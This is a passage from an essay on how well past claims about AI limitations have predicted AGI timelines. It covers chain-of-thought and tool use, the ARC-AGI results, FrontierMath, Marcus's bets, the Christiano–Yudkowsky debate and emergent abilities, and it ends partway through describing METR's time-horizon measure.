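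A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap avoids the limit, because it runs a new pass for every token and can read what it has already written. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Their proof shows that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training will find it or that it will get through ten thousand steps without a mistake.

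Real models seem to use their writing in this way. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* found that the amount Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote grew in proportion to the number of logical steps. External memory can help other designs too. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes non-transformer models that compress everything they read into a fixed-size memory. After learning to use a memory tool on logic problems with up to 10 parts, they could solve problems with 1,000. They improved much less on the Tower of Hanoi, where the length of the answer grows exponentially.

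Written reasoning isn't always enough. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, gave models part of a hidden logical formula and 32 examples of its output, and asked for the next term. To find it, a model has to work out what all the known terms contribute and cancel that from the examples. A guess is right one time in 220. The researchers tested two frontier models at high reasoning effort, with and without the ability to run code:

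| Known terms | Sol 5.6 alone | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Shojaee and colleagues defended their ban on tools by asking how a model that can't reliably reason through a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. On this task, the models could write the code. Koplow and colleagues also let two smaller models solve a step with code, then left the working program in view but stopped the models from running it. Accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, so the models' earlier success depended on running the program.

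A proof about a single pass through the model therefore covers only one component of an AI system. To show that AI will never do X, a proof would have to cover the model together with its notes, tools and repeated attempts. With enough memory, a system that can write and run any program has the same theoretical limits as computers in general. The theorems don't show whether it will find the right program with a reasonable amount of computation, which is a practical question.

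### Whether AGI needs the ability

Marcus himself pointed out that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which he called a weakness in Apple's argument. He answered that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, so human mistakes don't excuse a model's. That is a reasonable goal, but a model that writes and runs a short program has that reliability, at least for this puzzle. Marcus replied that the code isn't always right either. If so, the limitation to worry about is unreliable programming, which has to be shown with programming tests rather than lists of moves.

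Some definitions of AGI require specific abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires long-term memory storage. People who rely on such a requirement should check whether their definition calls for a result or a mechanism. An employer who wants an assistant to remember what the team decided last month may not care whether it learned this permanently or looked it up in a file. Hendrycks and colleagues do care, and treat such lookups as workarounds that hide the gap. The same failure can therefore rule out AGI under their definition and be a minor inconvenience under OpenAI's, which is about economically valuable work.

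AGI can do without some other abilities, such as mental arithmetic or moving disks in one's head, because there is another way to get the same result. You can test whether an ability is one of these by writing down the result AGI has to deliver, without saying how, and looking for another method that delivers it reliably at an acceptable cost. Often there is none. The million-move run worked because the task came in identical small steps and people already knew the strategy. Nobody knows a similar way to break down the question of which research problem deserves the next five years.

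An ability can also be necessary for AGI but unnecessary for the AI research that leads to AGI. Under the strict definition in the surveys, AGI must be able to do plumbing. Improving how AI systems learn takes programming, mathematics and skill at choosing experiments, but it doesn't require hands. Suppose human researchers would need 20 more years to build a robot that can do a plumber's job, but AI takes over the research after five years and works ten times as fast. The remaining 15 years of work would then take 18 months, and the robot would be ready after six and a half years.

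These numbers are invented, and the speed-up is the weakest of them. Engineers have to build robots and test them in real kitchens, which takes time however clever the designer is. If half of the remaining work couldn't be sped up, the robot would take a little over 13 years, which is still well short of 20. So even when AGI strictly requires an ability, and people are right about how long they would take to develop it themselves, it may take less time than that.

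### Reading too much into success

Even if failures are often weaker evidence than they seem, Yudkowsky's 2017 essay offers a reason to be cautious about giving successes more weight. People are unsure how much thinking a task requires and how easily a machine can avoid that thinking, so the first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people had overestimated most. Similarly, in auctions the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the lot.

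Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It used special chips to examine about 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules its engineers worked out with chess experts. Almost none of this was useful for anything except chess, although some people had expected that beating the world champion would require progress towards AGI. Yudkowsky saw the victory as mostly a discovery about chess, that a computer could play it this well without methods that generalise.

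Yudkowsky interpreted AlphaGo differently. This DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. It learned from human games and playing against itself which moves looked promising, and used that to guide its search. Yudkowsky thought its success mostly showed that existing methods could go further towards generality than he had expected, though he didn't claim they would scale to AGI. Later work supports him. In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which used one learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting with only the rules.

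The method behind a success matters more than how impressive the task seemed beforehand. A success is evidence about AI in general if the same method works on tasks its designers didn't have in mind, but it is mostly evidence about one task if the method works only on that task.

Critics of AI have warned against the opposite error for decades. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called it the first-step fallacy, the assumption that AI research is on a continuous path to general intelligence, so that any improvement brings it closer. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) restated the argument for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The first of the four fallacies she listed is that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum,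 and she identified common sense as the obstacle that keeps interrupting progress along it.

Dreyfus and Mitchell are right that a success in AI doesn't guarantee a path to AGI, but they don't show that no such path exists. Their argument was stronger when each system did only one thing, and it is harder to apply to a model as versatile as Fable 5.2. That versatility is what you would hope to see if current progress led to AGI, although there could still be an obstacle ahead.

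The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) that when people hear that a machine has performed a task, they credit it with the competence that a person who performed it would have. Someone who can tell you that a photo shows people playing frisbee can also tell you roughly how far a frisbee flies, but the captioning systems of the time couldn't. Current models can, but the gap between GPT-6 Astra's results on puzzle games and on real work shows that the warning still applies.

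People also make Brooks's mistake with failures. Marcus observed that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the Tower of Hanoi. If an adult couldn't solve it with the instructions in front of them, you would doubt that they were any good at mathematics. That inference is sound because these abilities tend to go together in people. But in July 2025, a month after the Apple paper appeared, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad without using tools.

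## How long stated limitations have lasted

Even if AI lacks an ability that AGI needs, the argument that AGI is far away still depends on how long AI will take to gain that ability. People have been forecasting this since about 1960, usually giving a reason, and many of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Translation and driving

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist, was the first person to work full-time on machine translation. In 1960 he argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible, and he based the argument on one short story. A boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." English speakers see at once that this pen is an enclosure for small children, because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel held that no existing or imaginable program could work this out, because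 it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical".

The limitation lasted about sixty years. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and two years later Douglas Hofstadter could still find enough mistakes in it to fill an article in *The Atlantic*. Language models began to handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's in the early 2020s, after training on a large share of the text on the internet, which is fairly close to the encyclopedia he thought nobody could supply. He was right that machines lacked this knowledge, and anyone who read him in 1960 and concluded that AGI was decades away was right too, but AGI did not arrive when machines gained the ability.

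The history of driverless cars is less clear-cut. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something very hard to program. Six years later, Google revealed that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles with only occasional human help. The limitation seemed to be disappearing quickly, which encouraged some overly optimistic forecasts. In 2015 Elon Musk said truly self-driving cars were two years away, and Marcus wrote in his 2022 open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, that Musk had "pretty much said the same thing every year since".

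Marcus's reason for doubt was the long tail of unusual situations. A car can learn common situations from huge amounts of data, but there is very little data on each rare one. In Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, he described a Tesla that drove towards a worker carrying a stop sign in the road and slowed down only when the driver stepped in. The car could recognise people, and it could recognise stop signs in their usual places. Marcus guaranteed that Musk would not ship a car that could drive itself anywhere a person can ("level 5") in 2022 or 2023, and Musk did not ship one in either year.

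Waymo, Google's former car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But the cars still had trouble with the kind of situation Marcus meant. Several entered a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California responded on 11 November by barring the cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country.

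Self-driving cars have overcome this limitation on city streets in the places Waymo serves, but they can't yet drive everywhere. The ten years between Google's announcement and the Phoenix service were spent largely on making the cars reliable, since a car that handles only 99% of junctions is useless as a taxi. Neither the delay nor the success is very informative about AGI, because Waymo's system is specialized for driving and can't do other tasks, such as translating Bar-Hillel's sentence.

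### Dreyfus and the chess program

Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, Hubert Dreyfus ridiculed forecasts of this kind and remarked that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Good players use their sense of the whole position to find the part of the board that matters, rather than counting through thousands of moves, and Dreyfus thought that programmers couldn't turn this into rules.

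In 1967 Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, beat Dreyfus at chess. Dreyfus protested that he had only been describing the programs of the time, which was partly fair, but his readers had reasonably taken him to mean more. Simon's prediction was further off, since its deadline passed in 1967 and Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997.

Dreyfus was right that general intelligence was not close in 1965, whatever one thinks of the models of 2026. But chess did not support that conclusion, because programs got good at it by counting through the moves, without the ability he had described. Someone who argued in 1965 that AGI was far away because computers couldn't play chess would have reached a true conclusion from a limitation that lasted two more years.

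### The least impressive thing AI can't do

Before he published his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky attended a conference panel where most of the well-known researchers agreed that AGI was a long way off. He asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident AI could *not* manage in the next two years. By his account, they were silent at first, and then two of them answered, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI.

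Asking for the least impressive thing that AI won't be able to do in two years is useful because the answer can soon be checked. Predicting that AI won't win a Nobel Prize in that time would be safe but uninformative. Naming the *least* impressive thing tests the limits of the speaker's understanding, and if experts can't do it for two years ahead, it is fair to ask how they know what AI will be unable to do in thirty. This argument isn't conclusive, since a parent can be certain that a two-year-old won't be an adult in two years without knowing which words the child will have learned by then. But the parent has seen other children grow up, and nobody has seen an AGI develop.

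One panellist answered that a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. This was right for the two years, and for several more. Simon had predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, a deadline that had passed three decades before the panel. In January 2026 the robotics company Figure released a video of a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in one four-minute run without a human operator. The video shows only one kitchen, so it doesn't show how well the robot would do in others. For 2026, Marcus forecast that domestic robots would be "all demo and very little product", as Taylor records in *2025 in AI predictions*. If AGI means matching people at mental work, a robot's ability to put away dishes is weak evidence for or against AGI being near.

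The other answer was Winograd schemas, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed in 2011 as a test of common sense. In a typical one, the system reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and has to say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" switches the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so grammar doesn't help. Guessing gets half of them right. The panellist said that recent systems scored 50 to 60%, and that nobody would reach 80 or 90% within two years, whatever technique they used.

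That forecast was also correct, but only just. OpenAI's GPT-2 got about 70% in February 2019. Later that year *WinoGrande*, which introduced a larger set of similar problems, reported 90% on the original ones with a language model trained further on the new set. Levesque's test had lasted eight years. GPT-2 and its relatives were plainly not AGI, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which Davis and Marcus co-wrote, treats the episode partly as a lesson in how much can go wrong when a stand-in task is used to measure intelligence.

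The eight-year figure depends on the chosen starting date. A Winograd schema is roughly Bar-Hillel's sentence as a quiz question, since both depend on knowing how big things are and what fits inside what. The limitation lasted about two years if counted from the 2017 panel, and nearly sixty if counted from Bar-Hillel's sentence in 1960.

### An exam, five pictures and research mathematics

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm from his labour economics course, and it got a D. He bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his exams before the end of January 2029. Caplan was sceptical because he had heard decades of AI hype and thought his exams tested understanding more than memory. After GPT-4 came out in March, he gave it a new exam that couldn't have been in its training data, and it got an A. He wrote that AI enthusiasts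 had raised false alarms for decades, but that GPT-4 was the advance they had been predicting.

Image generators in 2022 were known for drawing the right objects but getting the relations between them wrong. Marcus pointed out in Scientific American that DALL-E 2 couldn't distinguish a red cube on top of a blue cube from a blue cube on top of a red one, and that Google's Imagen drew astronauts riding horses when asked for a horse riding an astronaut. Some critics thought this showed a fault in the whole approach that bigger models would not fix. The blogger Scott Alexander thought bigger models would fix it, and in June 2022 he bet a reader that by June 2025 a model would get at least three out of five difficult pictures right in every detail, with ten attempts at each. One of the pictures was a stained-glass window showing a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key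 in its mouth.

Three months later Alexander announced that Imagen had won him the bet. Readers disagreed, partly because Google didn't let Imagen draw people and he had asked for robots instead, and he retracted the claim. The image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025 settled the bet in his favour. The limitation had lasted a few months or nearly three years, depending on how strictly one reads "right in every detail".

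FrontierMath was a more serious attempt to make a benchmark that would last, but models solved most of it within two years. Epoch AI published it in November 2024 with hundreds of original problems written by mathematicians, many of which take a specialist hours or days. The best models at the time solved under 2%. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, expected the hardest problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%, although the version it released the following spring solved only about 10% in Epoch's own test. Benjamin Todd, who is more bullish than most, forecast 32% for the end of 2026. His October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models had reached 94% by September. AGI Society cites an OpenAI figure of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra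 on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems.

These scores call for some caution because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, which it disclosed only after the o3 announcement. But prior access can't explain success on questions that nobody had answered. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about whether loops in a network can always cover every link exactly twice. The ability is real, and it arrived well within Tao's "several years". A mathematician told in 2024 that AI would do this by 2026 might well have expected AGI by then too, but the same generation of models falls short of Epoch's standard for employees.

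### ARC-AGI

In 2019, François Chollet set out to build a test that nobody could prepare for. Each puzzle in the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or facts, only ideas that children have by about age four, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be inside other shapes. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old ones is useless. A typical puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds, and two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%.

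The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the test with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the test resisted most approaches for five years. Language models grew enormously over that time but hardly improved at it. Letting models reason at length before answering changed this. In December 2024, o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computation.

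That month Chollet said that AGI will be here when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, a criterion that Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) repeat in *ARC Prize 2025*. Because the criterion covers every test of this kind that anyone could devise, passing a single test can't show that AGI has arrived, though one test that AI still fails is enough to show that it hasn't. Each time AI passes a test, the designers have to try to build another, until they can no longer do so.

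Chollet and colleagues released version 2 of ARC in March 2025, with the same format but harder rules, which take people about five minutes to work out. The winner of that year's contest scored 24%. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on version 2, their prompt contained grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. They inferred that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training, but couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had helped.

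Version 3 replaced the grids with 135 puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has a handful of possible actions on a board of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The score for each level is the square of the ratio of human moves to AI moves, so an AI that needs 20 moves where a typical successful human needs 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more, but a model that completed only the first level of a five-level game, in as many moves as a human, would still get 6.7% for that game. Models that scored less than 1% were therefore finishing few of the deliberately easy opening levels, or taking far more moves than a human to finish them.

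ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that at least two people out of roughly ten finished each game. Individual players did much less well. In ARC Prize's data on the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, people completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and in two of the games only two players succeeded.

In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, an interview from the spring, the foundation's president Gregory Kamradt was pleased to have a falsifiable claim: people can do these problems and AI can't, so AGI isn't here. Speaking for himself, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer Kamradt hired, said that only a system from a completely new paradigm would saturate the benchmark. He thought the transformer probably wouldn't be the reason for its success, and that it might not even use backpropagation,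 the procedure that trains practically all current models. He said no big lab would saturate the benchmark with money and computing power.

In May the failures still looked deep. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* went through 160 recordings of the two models' games. They often saw what a button did, such as rotating an object, without working out what the rotation was for. They mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong. Sometimes they won a level by luck and carried a wrong theory into the next one. Then the scores moved:

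| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, relying on its own notes | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The later entries come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2's perfect score also depended on a harness that preserves the model's reasoning.

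Poor elicitation caused part of the early failure. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from researchers at Duke University. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness, so the lack of a harness didn't explain every failure. In July OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's score just by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. The foundation had decided against special harnesses because an AGI wouldn't need one. That is a reasonable rule for recognising AGI, but it made the scores a poor guide to how far away the ability was.

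Donkers's forecast failed in about five months, and a big lab built the system that disproved it. OpenAI hasn't made Astra's design public, so he could still be right about the new paradigm, but the contest entries make that hard to believe. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open-source language model, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard after running offline on a single graphics card for nine hours. The model uses attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, and Frieder credits the result to many small choices in design and training. His system is weaker evidence of general ability than Astra because it was tailored to the contest, but it doesn't look like the product of a new paradigm.

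ARC Prize's staff were also surprised. They had expected even an AI that won the games to need far more exploration than a person, but found that once a model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

The foundation refuses to call Astra AGI because the games have fixed rules and endings and because, as it said at the launch, a perfect score wouldn't be proof. By Chollet's criterion, the foundation would also have to run out of new tests before calling a model AGI. Leading models took about six years to pass 90% on version 1, sixteen months on version 2 and a little over five months on version 3. These are only three data points, and the labs paid far more attention to the later versions, but the trend is worth watching because Chollet's criterion depends on the designers running out of ideas.

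ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself. A test of self-improvement seems unlikely to be easy for ordinary people, who can't do it at all. If the foundation has to turn to self-improvement to find something hard for AI, that would be a sign that the gap in Chollet's criterion is closing.

### Marcus's five tasks and ten tasks

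Marcus ended his letter to Musk with five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029: follow a film and explain what is going on, answer questions about a novel reliably, cook competently in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. He offered to bet $100,000 that AI would manage at most two. Others soon raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk never replied.

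AI seems to have passed two of these tests already, or to be close to passing them. At the end of 2025, Taylor thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension test, and models have become much stronger in the year since. Astra has formalised and verified the proof about fluid flow that another OpenAI model found, though one proof, even a hard one, doesn't show that it could do the same for any proof someone might pick. Whether AI has passed the coding test depends on how the test is interpreted. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes software projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, so length is no longer the obstacle. But few human programmers meet the "bug-free" standard in 10,000 lines. The film test is harder to judge without a version that both sides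 accept, and AI is still far from passing the cooking test.

In early 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that AI would achieve more than two of the five tasks before 2030 at 96%, on a page that also asks *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. If they are right, the limitations Marcus picked will have lasted less than eight years. That would remove these five as reasons to think AGI is far away, but it wouldn't refute his claim, made the year he picked them, that AGI was probably decades away. In June 2024 he openly added the condition that a single system would have to do three of the tasks. He says this was always implied, and it is a fair requirement for a system that is supposed to be general.

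The bet in the Metaculus question has harder terms. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 2024), Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs to be about 91% sure of winning to expect to break even. They left out physical tasks because Brundage knew less about robotics and neither wanted the result to depend on hardware.

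Four of the ten carry over from the earlier list: the film, the novel, the code and the proofs. The others are:

- accurate short biographies and obituaries
- legal briefs without invented cases
- learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- books that could win a Pulitzer Prize
- screenplays that could win an Oscar
- scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize

Marcus predicted that no system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and Taylor judged him correct. Astra's results on the ARC games have since made the video-game task look very achievable. Thirteen months remain before the deadline, and a panel of judges will decide the outcome.

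Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win. He therefore needs AI to complete at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, and if it completes only one, it must also complete the other seven tasks. A reader pointed out under the announcement that hardly any human can do these three things, so succeeding at them would show more than AGI. Marcus could easily win the bet in a world where AI does most office work better than the people it replaced. AGI Society notes that Marcus still cited the ten tasks in September in response to Huang's statement that AGI had arrived. They are a sensible answer to such a vague claim, but three of them are very late milestones.

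### Which limitations last

Nobody has drawn a random sample of the things people have said AI couldn't do. The collections that circulate are full of embarrassing mistakes, such as experts saying something would take years when it took three months. These make better stories than claims that have held up, such as that robots wouldn't empty the dishwasher, which they mostly still don't. Collections of near-term forecasts have the opposite bias. Most of the predictions for 2025 that Taylor scored had expected too much of AI, and she points out that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot.

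We know only a minimum duration for limitations that still stand, but leaving them out of an average makes limitations look shorter-lived than they are. If critics named ten limitations in 2021, of which five will last two years and five will last forty, only the short ones will have ended by 2026. The average for those five is two years, while the average for all ten is 21.

Benchmarks are a special case because designers aim them just beyond the best current systems. A test on which every model scores zero, or which every model passes, can't be used to compare them. AI had been failing at research mathematics since the field began in 1956, but FrontierMath appeared only when models were good enough for someone to want to measure it, and it then "fell" in under two years. Progress was fast in that period, but the benchmark didn't cover the decades of failure before it.

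Even with those warnings, some differences between the lasting cases and the brief ones are clear. In January, Chollet and colleagues proposed that AI could reliably take over a kind of task when the model's training covers the necessary knowledge and its answers can be checked. They were describing the systems of 2025, and their rule fits exams, code and mathematics well. It fits the ARC games only in part, because the games show whether the player has won but were meant to require almost no knowledge.

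Tolerance for mistakes seems to matter at least as much. Alexander needed only one good picture out of ten, and Caplan's bet allowed a failed exam, but a driverless taxi has to handle each junction correctly the first time. Nearly all the limitations that have lasted into late 2026 involve tasks that must go right almost every time in uncontrolled conditions, such as working in any kitchen, driving on any road or writing any program without a bug. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the nature of this gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

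Bar-Hillel's sentence doesn't fit that pattern. It was short, clean and easy to check, but machines failed on it for sixty years because nobody had a method that could give them so much ordinary knowledge. Once the method existed, machines succeeded at Winograd schemas, economics exams and questions about novels within a few years of each other, because these seemingly separate problems were largely the same problem.

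Most of the sceptics were right about what was wrong with the AI of their time. Translation programs lacked knowledge of the world, and that problem lasted sixty years. Image generators confused the rider with the horse for three years. In May 2026 the best models mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, a problem that lasted a few months. The diagnoses were about equally good, although the problems lasted for very different lengths of time.

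## Whether progress gives advance notice

If AI abilities always took years to develop, a score of zero on a task would be good evidence that AI was still far from doing it well, because people would first see AI do it badly, then passably. A score of zero is much weaker evidence of a long wait if an ability can appear between one model and the next.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual progress

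Since 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that before one AI system does something very well, another will do it slightly worse. His reasons are largely economic. If a task is valuable, many people will try to automate it, and even a mediocre system will usually be worth having. AI could jump from useless to excellent only if all of them missed every stage in between, which becomes less likely as more people and money enter the field.

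Gradual progress in this sense can still be very fast. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than twenty years. Scott Alexander summarised the dispute on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in 2022, and a reader who expected neither kind of doubling called it a discussion between an extreme position and a "hyper-extreme" one.

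Yudkowsky accepts that some quantity usually rises smoothly, but doubts that anyone will know beforehand which quantity to measure or what will happen at each value. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. As the workers added layers of uranium and graphite, the average number of new neutrons produced by each neutron rose gradually. Any reaction died out while that number was below one, but doubled every couple of minutes once it was slightly above one. Yudkowsky also notes that human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzees', yet chimpanzees have made no partial progress towards reaching the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful at every stage.

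AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can be cited as evidence of either gradual or sudden progress. One Astral Codex Ten reader granted that its strength might have risen smoothly inside DeepMind, but thought this made the continuity view useless, since in hindsight you can always find some measure and period that fit a straight line. Another noted that its main components had appeared in public papers years earlier, and that people were surprised by the combination. So gradual progress inside a company may give outsiders no notice. OpenAI's 2026 proof about fluid flow raises the same problem, because it was produced with an unreleased model.

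In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky compared odds on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that standard, each solving five of the six problems and missing only the hardest. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives Google's score as 35 out of 42.

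The result favoured Yudkowsky, but only modestly. He had given gold at least twice the probability that Christiano had, which should at least double the odds in favour of his way of forecasting. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky's at about 67% or more. Both had thought gold unlikely. As Christiano's argument predicts, a slightly worse system did come first, but only a year earlier, when DeepMind's systems scored 28, one point below gold.

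### Emergent abilities and how researchers score them

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported results that seemed to support Yudkowsky's view. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic problems, small versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right, but accuracy rose sharply once the model was big enough.

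In their 2023 response, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring creates most of the jumps. If a long sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, the score of a model that gets more and more digits right will stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. When they gave partial credit, GPT-3's sudden improvement at arithmetic became gradual. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

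Small errors on each move explained some of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, and small improvements can produce a jump in the same way. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the model has the same chance of getting each step right. The chance of finishing is that number multiplied by itself 50 times:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
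| 0.92 | 1.5% |
| 0.94 | 4.5% |
| 0.96 | 13% |
| 0.98 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 61% |

Accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, while success on the whole task rises from about 0.5% to about 60%. Someone who tested the first model on the whole task 100 times would have a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and might report that AI can't do the task. Measuring individual steps would show that the model already got nine out of ten right.

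Schaeffer and colleagues' reply therefore helps a forecaster who knows which steps a task involves. It helps an employer less, because a bridge design with one fatal error is unusable. The reply also doesn't work if the difficulty is concentrated in a few steps, as Pushkin and Abbé found in one of the puzzles from the Apple dispute. A model that always fails the same step of a 50-step task and gets the rest right has an average accuracy of 98%, but will never complete the task.

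Later research is consistent with both gradual improvement and real jumps. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small models from different random starting points. On some tasks, a copy either learned the skill or didn't, with little in between. The share of copies that learned it rose smoothly with model size. A company that can afford only one enormous training run could therefore see a sudden jump, even though the probability of success had been rising all along.

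Akshit Sinha and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that accuracy per step often falls during long tasks, partly because a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. Reasoning models largely avoided this. The simple multiplication above would then be roughly right for reasoning models but too optimistic for others.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale of AI ability has equal units like the degrees of the Celsius scale. A benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another, but how large the improvement looks depends on the test. If that is right, "sudden" and "gradual" describe a test score as much as an ability, and a forecaster needs a measure that tracks what they care about.

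### METR's time horizon

The best-known attempt at such a measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

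METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the successful times. The model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

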